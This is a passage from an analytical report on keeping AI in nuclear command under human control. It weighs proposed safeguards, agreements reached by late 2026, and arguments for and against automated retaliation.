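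The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Unlike earlier pledges to "keep a human in the loop", such safeguards can be specific enough for an inspector or a commander to tell whether people are following them.

Kimball, the association's director, had given some examples in July:

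- AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to the systems that launch weapons.
- Command systems should contain automatic "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval.
- Planners should not use AI to choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war.
- Nuclear powers should report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command.

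The ban on connections would stop a software error from firing a missile, but it would not prevent the imagined launch above, which the president orders because of a false warning. A safeguard against that would have to govern the warning itself. For example, it might forbid officers to count two sensors as independent if one AI program had processed the data from both, or require someone to check the direct sensor data before the president's briefing.

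Checking AI output takes time. FAS (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' account of its workshop, reports that presenters worried more about AI output meant for rapid decisions than about output people have time to check. Under launch on warning, nearly all output is meant for rapid decisions. Giving people more time may therefore strengthen human control more than any rule about software.

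The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* objects to strict limits. It argues that a president with only a few minutes already decides badly, and that an AI tool that could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of several possible strikes might allow a more careful choice. This is plausible when a president is choosing between strikes after a confirmed attack. But after a false warning, the most important choice is whether to strike at all, and a fast, well-presented list of strikes might distract the president from it.

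Rules on software are also very hard to verify, because satellites cannot observe programs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, recommends that countries manage the risk partly by limiting themselves. A country can benefit from this without an agreement. If the United States keeps any single program from processing both sets of sensor data, it lowers the risk of an American mistake whatever Russia does.

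### Reviews, tests and a numerical limit

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear power to carry out reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaves largely as designed, that tests can show whether it works and that human judgement is central to decisions. Any of these assumptions may be wrong when a system uses AI.

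Good reviewers might have caught the June 1980 fault by asking what would happen if a circuit corrupted the filler messages. But finding a weakness doesn't ensure that it gets fixed, as NORAD's rejected request for a separate test computer shows. AI software also changes often, so a review can be out of date within months. Reviewers could require a new review after every major update, though that would delay updates that fix known faults.

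Governments might agree on common testing standards more easily than on limits on weapons. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that much military AI has commercial origins, so many of the tests for it are already public. Governments could refer to these tests without revealing secret programmes. Perry World House answers the objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement by arguing that armed forces adopt it slowly. However, a public test would not show how a program handles secret warning data, so passing one could only be a minimum requirement.

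An article in War on the Rocks proposes a stricter rule that would set a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of an accidental launch. The advantage is that governments would have to consider the whole system, including AI that only advises. However, it would be hard to show that a country met the limit. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, the rule used earlier for classifiers implies that a country would need about 30,000 years without a mistaken launch to be 95 percent confident of meeting it. About fifty years without one show only, with the same confidence, that the yearly risk has been below about 6 percent.

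Engineers would have to estimate the risk from its parts, and errors shared between two checks could make the estimate badly wrong, as they can with two sensors. A numerical limit would be more useful as a reason to look for shared errors than as proof that a system was safe.

### Hotlines and shared warning data

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. In 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data from their warning systems, but it never opened.

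Such links work best when a real launch has a harmless explanation. In 1995, for example, officers at a shared centre might have given the Russian radar crews Norway's notice of its research rocket.

Links are much less useful against a false report of a massive attack. A government would deny having launched missiles whether or not it had, so its denial would be almost worthless as evidence. Shared sensor data would be somewhat better, particularly for Russia, whose satellites may not watch the American missile fields continuously. But an attacker could falsify the data it shared, and a leader with ten minutes left to decide would know that. Officers who had compared the other side's data with their own for years would have some basis for trusting it.

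### What governments had done by December 2026

No government is known to have adopted the more specific safeguards. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps for managing those risks. The dialogue is still a change, because the United States had broken off strategic stability talks with Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and China had not followed up on a November 2023 meeting with American officials about nuclear arms control.

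The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more decisions than the Biden–Xi statement did, but requiring humans to be "involved" in a decision is weaker than requiring them to control it. Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

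The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 urging nuclear powers to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command under human control. Perry World House wrote a year later that governments had still not formally committed to renouncing AI that launches weapons by itself. The pledges so far are political statements, which a later leader can drop.

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the defence bill for 2027. The Senate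 Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December. Section 1638, which remained the law in the meantime, is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular use of AI.

### Automating the response

Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build its own version of Russia's Perimeter. They believe an automated system would remove any hope an enemy might have of destroying Washington before a president could respond.

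There is also a safety argument for automation: leaders who are sure of retaliation need not decide in haste. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* describes this argument in the case of Perimeter. It holds only if the system waits until it detects nuclear explosions before launching. If the system responded to sensor warnings, it would launch on a false one without anyone able to question it. Winnefeld's delayed response would similarly reduce the pressure to decide quickly, but a president would still have to give the order.

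In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) studied a more aggressive use of automation. They surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary crisis in 2030. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention. The others read that people controlled the launch.

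Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The politicians were nine points more likely to favour backing down when the threat was automated, but on average did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer.

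Chance is another possible explanation. If 100 politicians answered yes or no and split evenly, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points either way. For 1,000 members of the public, it would be about six points, so the public's result is much more reliable.

The survey is about nuclear threats made to win something, so it does not test Lowther and McGiffin's claim that automation would deter an attack on Washington. It does suggest that a leader who is losing a war might see a benefit in automation. It also suggests that a leader could have a reason to claim to have such a system without building one, and other countries would find the claim extremely hard to check.

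Schwartz and Horowitz themselves oppose automated launch because of the risks of malfunctions, hacking and automation bias. They cite the faulty flight software that contributed to fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They propose a binding international ban that each country would also write into its own law. They concede that verification might be impossible, but think a public promise would give countries more reason not to cheat. They also want nuclear powers to protect their ability to retaliate, so that no leader feels a need to automate launch.

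### When the president believes a false warning

Most of these proposals work by making a false warning less likely or by helping someone doubt it. The table shows how much each would help if a false warning still convinced the president that an attack was coming.

| Proposal | Effect if the president is convinced |
|---|---|
| Delayed response, with immediate launch still allowed | Little, because a president who feels certain can launch at once |
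| Deleting launch-on-warning options | Some: no deadline, but the president can pick another strike |
| ICBMs off alert | The silo missiles cannot leave before the truth comes out; submarines still can |
| Retiring the ICBMs | The same, and permanent |
| Pledges of human control | None, because the president is the human in control |
| Separating warning AI from launch systems | None |
| Fail-safe reviews and testing | None by that stage |
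| Hotlines and shared data | Little, unless they change the president's mind |
| Automated retaliation after explosions | Some, if the president trusts it enough to wait |

Only changes to the missiles themselves would physically prevent a launch, and those changes would apply only to the ICBMs. The president could still order submarines to fire, but would have less reason to hurry without the need to launch ICBMs before their silos were hit.

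Winnefeld's plan would protect against a president convinced by a false warning if it applied to every retaliatory strike, even when the president was certain that an attack was under way. In a real attack, the United States would lose any silo missiles destroyed before it retaliated. The plan would also be only a policy, which a president with sole authority to order a launch could overrule during the same conference call. If the warheads had instead been removed from the 400 missiles, no president could put them back in half an hour.
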